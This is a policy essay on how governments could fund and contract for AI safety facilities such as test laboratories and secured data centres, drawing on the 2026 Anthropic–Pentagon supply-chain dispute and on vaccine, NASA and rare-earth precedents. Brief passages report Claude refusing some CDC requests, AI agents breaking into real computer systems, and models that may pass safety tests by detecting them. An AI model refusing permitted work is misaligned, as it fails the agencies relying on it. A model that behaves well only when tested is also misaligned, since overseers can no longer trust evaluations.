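A ten-year contract for a secured data centre protects the builder only if the government keeps paying for ten years. American agencies can rarely promise that, even when they want to. They can also change their minds about a supplier quickly, as one did with Anthropic in 2026.

### What a federal agency can promise

Congress usually gives agencies money for one year at a time, and the Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, so annual contracting is the default. The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) explains that Congress lets the Pentagon use longer arrangements for only a limited number of programmes.

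A federal contract that appears to last five years is often a one-year contract with four option years. The agency can use each option or let it lapse, but the supplier must deliver if the agency uses it. The published value of a contract is often the most the agency may spend, and the amount it has committed to spend may be far smaller.

The government can also end most contracts partway through a year by "termination for convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. It then pays for the work already done, usually with a reasonable profit, but doesn't cover the profit the supplier expected to make later.

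Multi-year contracting is the main exception. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, allows contracts of up to five years, or longer if a statute permits. The agency does not need to have all the money when it signs (*17.104 General*), but it can cancel every year after the first (*17.106-1 General*). Under *Subpart 17.1*, failing to tell the supplier that next year's money is available also counts as cancellation.

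The supplier then receives a cancellation charge, capped by the contract, for costs it would have recovered over the remaining years. This makes a multi-year contract much safer for a builder than a series of options. However, a civilian agency can sign one only if its need is reasonably firm and likely to continue. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, might struggle to show this for AI testing, since the administration has changed its mind about CAISI several times. The rule therefore favours purchases with steady demand, where suppliers have the least need for a long contract.

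### The price of a yearly renewal

Suppose a test facility costs $200 million, lasts five years and has no other use, and investors want a 10% return. (These figures are invented.) Under a firm five-year contract, the government must pay about $53 million at the end of each year towards the capital cost, because five such payments, discounted at 10%, are worth $200 million today.

Now suppose the government commits to one year, and each later renewal has only a 75% chance. The second payment then has a 75% chance of arriving, the third 56%, the fourth 42% and the fifth 32%. Investors will break even on average if the yearly payment P satisfies

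P × (1/1.1 + 0.75/1.1² + 0.75²/1.1³ + 0.75³/1.1⁴ + 0.75⁴/1.1⁵) = $200 million.

The sum in brackets is about 2.44, so P is about $82 million, or 56% more than under the firm contract.

| Chance of each renewal | Chance that the contract lasts five years | Yearly payment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $53 million | None |
| 95% | 81% | $58 million | 9% |
| 90% | 66% | $63 million | 20% |
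| 75% | 32% | $82 million | 56% |
| 50% | 6% | $122 million | 132% |

If the government renews every year at $82 million, it pays about $410 million over five years for a facility that would have cost $264 million under a firm contract. On average, though, the contract lasts only about three years, so the government pays about $250 million, slightly less than under the firm contract, for three years of testing instead of five.

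Established suppliers seem to face much less risk than this. The Congressional Research Service estimates that multi-year weapons contracts save a few to several percent, and part of that probably comes from buying parts in bulk. The 10% premium that Ryan found for solar power sold to Indian states is also closer to the 95% row than to the 75% row. A company that has built submarines for decades can be fairly sure that the navy will order more. The first laboratory for testing AI models would have no history of repeat orders, so a lower figure is plausible, but there are too few cases to estimate it.

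A cancellation charge can remove the premium. If the government cancelled after two years of $53 million payments, investors would still have about $131 million to recover. A charge that always covered the whole unrecovered amount would return the yearly payment to $53 million, and one that covered half would lower it to about $67 million.

Investors would not need a premium for renewal risk if another customer would immediately rent the facility at the same price. Renewal risk therefore matters most for evaluation infrastructure and the special features of an SL5 data centre, which are harder to rent to other customers.

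### What governments have bought from developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two-year contracts worth up to $200 million each (Bowden 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). At the full amount, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year. That is about 1% of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and would cover roughly half a day of the $70.7 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, due in the year to September 2027.

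Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI made a similar offer, and Google charged less. Amazon's offer of up to $1 billion in cloud credits to intelligence agencies is also a discount to win future business. Such deals give a developer no income to borrow against, and an agency loses little money by leaving.

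These sums are too small to influence how many training clusters a developer builds, but they are large compared with spending on safety testing. One contract's $200 million ceiling is about 13 times CAISI's 2026 funding and would roughly cover the setup costs of the proposed CAISI+. The Pentagon could therefore be an important customer for a test laboratory, even though it is a minor one for Anthropic.

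The 2025 contracts bought some advice about safety. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four developers agreed to build prototypes for military use and to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of coming models. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and threat briefings. The published parts mention briefings, seminars and simulations but no laboratory or reserved computing power, although the government blacked out the descriptions of some later additions.

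Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies have a conflict of interest here too, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on speculative dangers. But developers see their unreleased models before anyone else, so their warnings could still help the Pentagon decide what to test.

### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon

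In 2025, Anthropic's position as a government supplier looked secure. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It believed Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance.

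On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions on lawful use. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential.

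Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on 4 March and then cancelled its contracts (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

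The effects spread beyond the Pentagon. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others stopped using Claude within about a week, though their work had nothing to do with the dispute. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

Yet parts of the government still wanted to work with Anthropic. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in an email to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April officials discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws. The military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

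### The case for the ban

The government argued that a military has to know its tools will work. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, though many Pentagon suppliers make weapons. He had earlier told the court that Anthropic wanted officials to call it for permission in real time if they needed an exception. The government also objected in principle to a private company deciding how an elected government may use force within the law.

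Two incidents gave the Pentagon more specific grounds. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government and cited both kinds of problem as reasons to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

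Anthropic had answers to both. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the military operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic cannot see what users ask Claude, change the model or shut it down once it is running on military systems, and the government eventually dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed version.

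Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that disliked the product could choose not to buy it. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government's concern about refusals is a good reason to choose another supplier for weapons, but a much weaker reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude or to forbid a defence contractor from buying it for unrelated work.

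### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September.

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could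 make a "clean break" instead of reviewing its systems one by one.

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. She pointed out that the Pentagon, in a memo justifying the designation, had complained of the company's hostility in the press. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

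The ban on Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon was still in force in early December. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

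Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and it had already done so. In May it signed agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for work on classified networks (Hashim, 2026, *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears*). By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and said that it would no longer depend on one provider (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

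### Could a test laboratory survive such a dispute?

Anthropic's two-year agreement lasted less than eight months. The other three developers kept working with the Pentagon, so one supplier in four lost its contract within the first year. That share happens to match the 75% renewal chance in the example, though four contracts are far too few to establish a rate.

The company could afford the loss. It had told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but Lin's injunction blocked many of them, and its sales to other customers kept growing. The owner of the $200 million test facility would be in much more trouble. By December the lawsuits had lasted nine months, long enough for the owner to lose about $40 million in payments at the firm-contract rate.

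Signing up several agencies would help less than it would if they made their decisions independently, because a presidential order can remove all of them in a day. If five agencies did decide independently and each had a 25% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of all five leaving in the same year would be about 0.1%.

Even when one agency is willing to buy, other parts of the government can interfere. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A laboratory under contract to test such a model might suddenly have nothing to test, so its owner would want the government to pay it to stay ready rather than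 pay for each test.

The September ruling may also weaken a supplier's defence against a government that doesn't pay. The National Law Review warns that the government could call a software company a supply chain risk merely because the company can cut off customers who owe it money. The owner of a secure computing cluster might therefore hesitate to threaten a government that pays late, whereas Indian companies with other power plants could presumably make such a threat.

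The question of which uses to allow would come up less often for a laboratory than for Anthropic, however, because a laboratory would sell test results rather than a tool for fighting wars. The Anthropic case also concerns only one government. Britain has funded UK AISI more steadily, but it runs that institute itself, so the funding is weak evidence of how Britain would treat an outside supplier.

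### Would reliance on government contracts make AI safer?

Government work can improve a developer's security. Anthropic earned its clearance through vetting that a private company cannot fully do for itself and that SL5 may require. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude also test each new version before military use, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. An agency whose staff depend on a model has a strong reason to want frank warnings about it.

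The agency may also want fewer refusals. A second report by The Intercept (2026) describes documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision. Fewer refusals are not always worse for safety, since the CDC needs answers about dangerous diseases that a public chatbot might reasonably withhold. But a developer that removes refusals to keep a customer is no longer basing that decision on what its model can safely do.

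Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because so little of its revenue was at stake. A developer that earned half its income from the government would find refusing much harder. OpenAI's agreement is evidence that a developer can take the contract and keep some limits. OpenAI says the agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which are close to the limits Anthropic wanted. Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though OpenAI had just won the work his company had lost. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether he is right, because the government blacked out the agreement's whole section on oversight.

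The appeals ruling gives every supplier a reason to be more accommodating to the Pentagon. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The majority would reply that the Pentagon still has to show a risk to national security, but the judges in the majority accepted safety training as part of that risk.

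The effect on reporting problems is less clear. In its memo, the Pentagon counted Anthropic's public statements and its executive's question about a military operation against the company. A supplier that reads the memo may raise its doubts only in private, or not at all. If the appeals court is right about the Pentagon's motive, a supplier can safely criticise policy as long as it accepts the contract terms. Until the courts agree, a cautious supplier will probably say less in public. In a court filing, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI.

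An independent tester would be more exposed to cancellation than a developer, because it is paid to find faults that its customer may not want to hear about, and it might have only one large customer. Suppose the $200 million laboratory is two years into a firm-price contract without a cancellation charge when it finds a serious fault in a model that the Pentagon wants to use. If it reports the fault and the Pentagon cancels the contract, its investors lose the $131 million they have yet to recover. A full cancellation charge would cover that loss, so it would make the laboratory freer to report faults as well as lowering the price of the contract. The laboratory's managers would still worry about winning the next contract.

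## What have public contracts achieved in other industries, and would they work for AI safety?

Vaccine makers, rocket companies and miners have all needed to spend heavily on capacity that only one or two large customers might want. The owner of an AI test laboratory would face a similar problem. Governments have tried several kinds of contract to solve it, with very different results.

### A guaranteed market for a vaccine

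In 2007, pneumococcal disease was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries could not afford it (MSF Access Campaign, 2020). Versions that covered the strains common in those countries were in late-stage trials. Manufacturers had little reason to build large plants for customers who could pay little and would press for lower prices once the plants were built.

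That year five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain the terms in *Advance Market Commitments*. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each contract also gave the manufacturer a share of the fund proportional to the yearly supply it promised, paid as a subsidy on its first sales. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, 15% of the projected need, which entitled each to $225 million.

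The link to promised supply mattered because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a sole supplier with a small plant would eventually have collected the whole fund. Building a bigger plant would only have brought in the money sooner.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the pneumococcal vaccine, and yearly supply exceeded 160 million doses. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the scheme, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those children would have received it without the commitment. Their best comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which the vaccine alliance Gavi supported in the same countries without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received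 the pneumococcal vaccine.

An evaluation published by Gavi is less favorable. It found that the commitment increased supply by making manufacturers more confident of demand, but that significant shortages persisted for the first three or four years. Gavi's demand forecasts were consistently too high, which later weakened that confidence. The evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the development of new vaccines, and the commitment mainly led companies to build plants for a product they already knew how to make.

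### Vaccine plants with nothing to do

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, American manufacturers could not make enough vaccine before the virus had spread. After that, the Department of Health and Human Services signed contracts in 2012 with two companies and a university to help pay for plants that could switch quickly to emergency production. The department spent about $400 million on buildings, equipment and training, and the three operators added about $205 million, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

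The department did not pay enough to keep the plants busy. Officials and one operator estimated that keeping a plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year, but before 2020 the department's orders totaled about $4 million a year on average. In 2018 reviewers found that two plants were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Private customers stayed away, partly because they feared that the government would push them out in an emergency. Officials avoided declaring the plants ready because the department would then have owed fees it could not afford.

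In May 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services reserved capacity at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant and two other Emergent sites, where workers had little experience of large-scale production when COVID-19 arrived. The department paid $27 million a month whether or not Emergent made anything, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). The contract required Emergent to keep the sites ready, but government inspectors had found serious faults at Baltimore before the department signed it.

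Emergent then contaminated one company's vaccine with another's. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that the department ended the contract in November 2021 after paying $330 million, and that 525 million doses were eventually wasted. Regulators released more than 180 million others.

Emergent would probably have found customers in 2020 even if the government had not reserved its capacity. Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed* reports that officials skipped competitive bidding because they feared private companies would take the capacity first. The emergency contract therefore mostly determined who could use the plant. The earlier construction money did more to create capacity, since Emergent's officials said the renovation roughly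 doubled what the plant could produce.

Steady funding might have been a better use of public money. Keeping the two remaining plants ready for the five years before the pandemic would have cost $300 million to $600 million. The government instead spent nearly $780 million to reserve them in 2020 and 2021, when neither had much practice.

### Six chances at a COVID-19 vaccine

The same government did much better with Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the programme backed six companies that used several technologies. This made a single scientific problem less likely to stop them all. If each company's vaccine had an independent 50% chance of success, there was a 98% chance that at least one would succeed. By late March 2021, three of the vaccines had emergency authorisation.

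The first orders, for 600 million doses, were worth about $12.8 billion, and GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) shows that their terms varied widely. Pfizer would receive $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Moderna received $430 million for clinical trials and other development, then a $1.2 billion order that the government paid for in stages. Moderna could earn another $3 a dose if it obtained authorisation by the end of January 2021. The government also had the option to buy up to 400 million more doses from Moderna.

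Pfizer might well have developed its vaccine without the American order, because governments everywhere would want one. The programme probably sped up Moderna's work more than Pfizer's, because Moderna needed money earlier and officials said that the staged payments helped its cash flow. The staged contracts also gave officials a better view of progress, because the five companies that took development money let them into their factories. Officials knew less about what was happening at Pfizer. Paying only for a finished product limits the government's loss if the supplier fails, but may give it less warning.

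### Cargo flights to the space station

NASA planned to retire the space shuttle in 2010, which would leave it about 40 metric tons short of the cargo capacity it needed for the International Space Station over the next five years. According to GAO's *NASA* (2009), the agency budgeted $500 million to help companies develop replacements. It paid them as they reached agreed milestones, under flexible agreements rather than ordinary government contracts, and the companies also invested their own money.

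NASA's *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (2014) describes the cargo systems that the programme supported at two companies. SpaceX's system launched on a Falcon 9 rocket in May 2012, well after the shuttle's planned retirement date. Milestones kept NASA from paying for work that companies had not done, but did not ensure that the work was finished on time.

Falcon 9 was cheap to develop. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used the agency's cost model to estimate what developing the rocket would have cost under a traditional approach and under a more commercial one. SpaceX told the House Science Committee that the estimates were about $4 billion and $1.7 billion, and that NASA had verified an actual cost of about $300 million.

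This suggests that NASA would have paid far more for a traditional programme, but milestone payments may not explain the whole difference. SpaceX's costs were far below even the commercial estimate, so some of the saving may be due to the company rather than the contract. SpaceX had already built a smaller rocket, Falcon 1, and might have developed a larger one later without NASA's help.

### A price floor for rare earths

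The Pentagon uses rare-earth magnets in fighter jets and drones. In July 2025 it made an agreement with MP Materials. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) describes MP Materials as the only American company mining rare earths at the time. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, the company will build a second magnet plant, which is due to open in 2028 with an estimated capacity of 10,000 metric tons a year.

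Under the agreement, the Pentagon promised MP Materials that buyers would take all of the plant's magnets for ten years. Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* says commercial customers can buy magnets once the Pentagon has what it needs. For ten years, the Pentagon will also pay MP Materials the difference if the price of neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material, falls below $110 a kilogram. Argus put the Chinese price at about $63 when the deal was announced. At that price, the Pentagon would owe about $47 million for every 1,000 metric tons of the material.

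The Pentagon also bought $400 million of preferred stock, becoming MP Materials' largest shareholder, and will share in the gains if prices are high. Two banks committed $1 billion in financing, according to Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*.

MP Materials already had a mine and a smaller magnet factory in Texas, so it would probably have kept making some magnets anyway. A plant of this size looks much less likely without the deal, since Chinese competitors could undercut its prices. So far, the deal has produced financing and construction plans, but no magnets from the new plant. The deal also leaves the Pentagon dependent on one company, which could demand better terms if the plant runs into trouble.

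### Is any safety result clear enough to buy in advance?

An advance market commitment needs a result that outsiders can measure and suppliers cannot easily fake. Vaccines can meet this condition because doctors can check whether vaccinated children fall ill less often. For AI, the most valuable result would be a method that makes very capable models reliably act as people intend, but nobody can yet write an adequate test for it. A model may behave well because it detects the test or because its developer trained it to pass. A government would therefore struggle to decide whether a supplier had earned the money.

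Security equipment is easier to specify. Engineers can measure how much a room weakens radio signals, and specialists can attack a chip to see whether it resists physical tampering. Suppose adding tamper resistance costs a chip maker $400 million and ordinary customers won't pay for it. A government could promise an extra $4,000 for each of the first 100,000 chips that pass the test. But if the maker produced only 10,000 a year, it would need ten years to recover its costs, and the design would be obsolete long before then. The government should therefore link the money to how many chips the maker commits to produce, as the vaccine scheme did with doses.

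Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) show in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the right terms also depend on how close the product is to completion. Builders already know how to shield a room, so a shielding contract mainly has to secure enough of it. A tamper-resistant AI chip needs more research, and its designers may need money before they have anything to sell.

The price is also difficult to set. Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $3.50 for the pneumococcal vaccine was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4% risk that manufacturers would refuse. The exact figure depends on what else the money could buy, but the vaccine was so valuable that going without it would have been much worse than overpaying. The same reasoning could justify generous payments for AI safety, but there is no comparable estimate of how much harm a safer chip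 or a better test would prevent, so a government cannot easily tell whether a high price is justified.

### What Britain and Europe are buying

Britain is already trying an advance market commitment for AI hardware. *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced in June 2026 that the UK government would spend £150 million on new chips for running AI models. The chips must meet specifications agreed in advance and outperform the best current hardware. They will become part of the national computing programme that includes Isambard-AI. The government planned to buy them that summer, but apparently had not announced a winner by early December.

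This commitment pays for performance rather than safety. Safety researchers may benefit because UK AISI has priority access to public computing, but the published terms do not reserve the new chips for them. The announcement also includes £18 million for hardware security research, which is closer to what an SL5 data centre needs. That is less than 2% of the £1.1 billion the government is spending on its wider hardware plan.

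The commitment may also have little effect on whether companies develop faster chips. Fractile, a British chip designer, raised more than £500 million in November from private investors and two public funds, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Chip designers have a huge commercial market, so £150 million of public orders is more likely to influence where they work and how soon they find a first customer. A commitment of the same size for tamper-resistant chips might have more effect on development, because those chips have fewer private buyers.

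Britain's £180 million scheme to act as an early customer for AI companies could pay for safety tools, because it asks companies to solve specific public problems. Its first two contracts are for software to help the armed forces run AI and for cheaper government computing, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Neither is for independent testing or protecting model weights.

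The European Union plans AI gigafactories, large computing centres that would combine public and private money. They are general training clusters, which private companies already build in large numbers. If public bodies agreed to buy computing time, the builder's income would be more certain, but the purchase would support safety only if they gave some of that time to safety researchers or required better protection than commercial customers demand.

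### Paying a laboratory to stay ready

An availability payment suits a test laboratory better than an advance market commitment does, because a government can pay for staff, equipment and access without specifying what the tests must find. The government also needs the laboratory to be staffed and ready at short notice, since the June 2026 executive order provides for at most 30 days of early access to a model, and hiring could use up that time.

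The idle vaccine plants suggest that paying for a facility is not enough. Testers need regular work to keep their skills and find faults in their procedures. New models appear often enough to provide that work, so the government could pay a fixed fee for readiness and a separate price for each test. The laboratory could also test for developers in quiet periods, but its contract would have to specify how much capacity the government can take in an emergency. Otherwise developers might avoid the laboratory, as vaccine companies avoided the plants.

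Emergent's contract shows why a promise of readiness is not enough. A government could test readiness with unannounced drills, giving the laboratory a model with a hidden fault and checking whether the testers find the fault. It could also check that the test environment has no route to the internet. The laboratory would lose part of its fee if it failed.

Deciding how much of the fee to put at risk is harder. The $200 million laboratory in the earlier example needed about $53 million a year to repay its investors. Suppose it also needs $40 million a year for staff and other running costs. If the government can withhold the full $93 million after a failed drill, lenders will charge more or refuse to lend. If it can withhold only the $40 million, lenders are safer, but taxpayers may keep paying $53 million a year for a laboratory that does not work. The government could withhold only running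 costs at first and gain the right to end the contract, with reduced compensation, after several failures.

### A ten-year contract for changing models

The Pentagon can specify ten years of neodymium-praseodymium purchases because the material will be the same in 2035, but an AI test may be out of date within months. A laboratory designed only to test chatbots would not have been equipped to test the agents that broke into real computer systems in 2026. If its contract had listed every test in advance, the laboratory's owner could have kept collecting payments for outdated tests.

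A government could still sign a long contract by setting different terms for different parts of the laboratory. It could commit to the building for ten years and to the chips for about five, roughly as long as Anthropic's chip leases. An independent panel could replace the tests every few months, within an agreed yearly budget. Hold-up would still be a risk, since the laboratory could charge too much for unexpected work, or the government could demand more tests for the same money. The contract would need a method for pricing changes and a third party to settle disputes.

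A price floor like MP Materials' would be a poor choice for ordinary computing power. If the market price of a fixed amount of computing fell by 30% a year, it would be about 17% of its starting level after five years, and a government that had guaranteed the starting price would be paying roughly six times the market rate. For safety research, the government would do better to buy a set number of chip-hours for a year or two, then compare prices again. The contract should reserve those hours even when commercial demand rises.

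### Milestones for a secured data centre

SL5 is too unproven for a government to order a full-scale centre at a fixed price and expect to get what it wants. NASA's approach would fit better. Suppose a pilot costs $300 million and the government offers $200 million of it. It might pay $20 million for an approved design, $60 million when the building passes its radio tests, $60 million when it survives an attack by government hackers, and $60 million when it runs a frontier model at an agreed speed. If the pilot did not survive the attack, the government would have spent $80 million, and the builder would have to fix the fault before receiving more.

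The builder needs a reason to contribute the other $100 million. SpaceX had one because it could hope to sell NASA regular cargo flights and launch satellites for other customers. A company that built only an SL5 pilot would have few other buyers, so it would probably want the government to promise to rent the building if the pilot worked. A developer that wanted to protect its own models would have more reason to share the cost.

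The government should also avoid milestones that reward only construction. The vaccine plants' operators paid about a third of the set-up costs, which gave them a stake in the project, but two of the plants still stood idle in 2018. An SL5 centre needs funding for guards, staff checks and repeated attack tests as much as it needs funding for construction.

### Would two suppliers be better than one?

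A second supplier protects the government against both failure and hold-up, but usually costs more. Suppose one large laboratory costs $200 million and two smaller ones cost $120 million each, or 20% more in total. If each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of failing, having two reduces the chance that the government ends up with no working laboratory from 10% to 1%. The two could also check each other's results.

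The laboratories must be independent of each other for this to work. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca were rival vaccine companies, but both relied on Emergent's Baltimore plant, so its failures disrupted both. Two AI testers could have a similar weakness if they rented the same computing cluster or if one developer could cut off both testers' access to its models.

Splitting the market also has drawbacks. Kremer and colleagues note that reserving money for later suppliers weakens the first supplier's reason to hurry. The vaccine scheme did this to encourage competition, but a third manufacturer qualified only in 2019, and the Gavi evaluation concluded that the scheme had done little to increase price competition. Paying for more than one test laboratory is probably still worthwhile because a second opinion is valuable in itself. But a second full-scale SL5 centre would cost tens of billions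 of dollars, so a government would do better to fund competing pilots and then choose one.

A government may have a conflict of interest if it becomes a shareholder, as the US government did at MP Materials. If it owned part of a frontier developer, it would lose money when its own testers delayed that developer's model. Owning shares in a company that makes shielding or security chips would create less of a conflict, although officials might still be tempted to write standards that favoured the company's products.

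### Grants, public ownership and legal duties

Long-term contracts are only one way to get safety capacity built. The alternatives differ most in who pays and in what happens when few customers appear.

| Arrangement | Who pays | If demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| Construction grant | Taxpayers, mostly at the start | The owner may be unable to pay staff |
| Availability payment | Taxpayers, every year | The facility stays ready but may do little |
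| Advance market commitment | Taxpayers, if a product meets the standard | A supplier still depends on how much the buyer promised to take |
| Public ownership | Taxpayers | The government owns an underused facility |
| Legal duty to test or protect models | Developers and their customers | Suppliers still have customers while the law lasts |

Grants are most useful for work that keeps its value without further funding. A grant can pay for published safety research or for software that copies websites for testing, and other researchers can use the results even if the team disbands. A grant to build a laboratory does not cover its operating costs, which was largely the problem with the vaccine plants.

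Public ownership avoids hold-up between the government and an outside owner, and makes sense when a facility handles secrets or has no commercial use. It does not guarantee steady funding, as CAISI's experience shows, or salaries that can compete with those developers pay.

A legal duty makes developers pay for the risks they create, and if it applies to all of them, it puts none at a disadvantage. It works best for requirements that inspectors can check, such as an independent test or a protected building. A general duty to do useful safety research would be much harder to enforce. A law also cannot produce a laboratory quickly, and suppliers may fear its repeal.

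A government could combine a legal duty with a shorter contract. Suppose a law will require independent tests starting in three years, and the laboratory takes two years to build. The government could promise an availability payment for the laboratory's first five years, minus whatever developers pay for tests. If the law took effect on time and developers paid $70 million a year, the government would owe $23 million of the $93 million annual fee. If a new legislature repealed the law, the government would owe the full fee for the rest of the contract, and investors would not bear the cost of the repeal.
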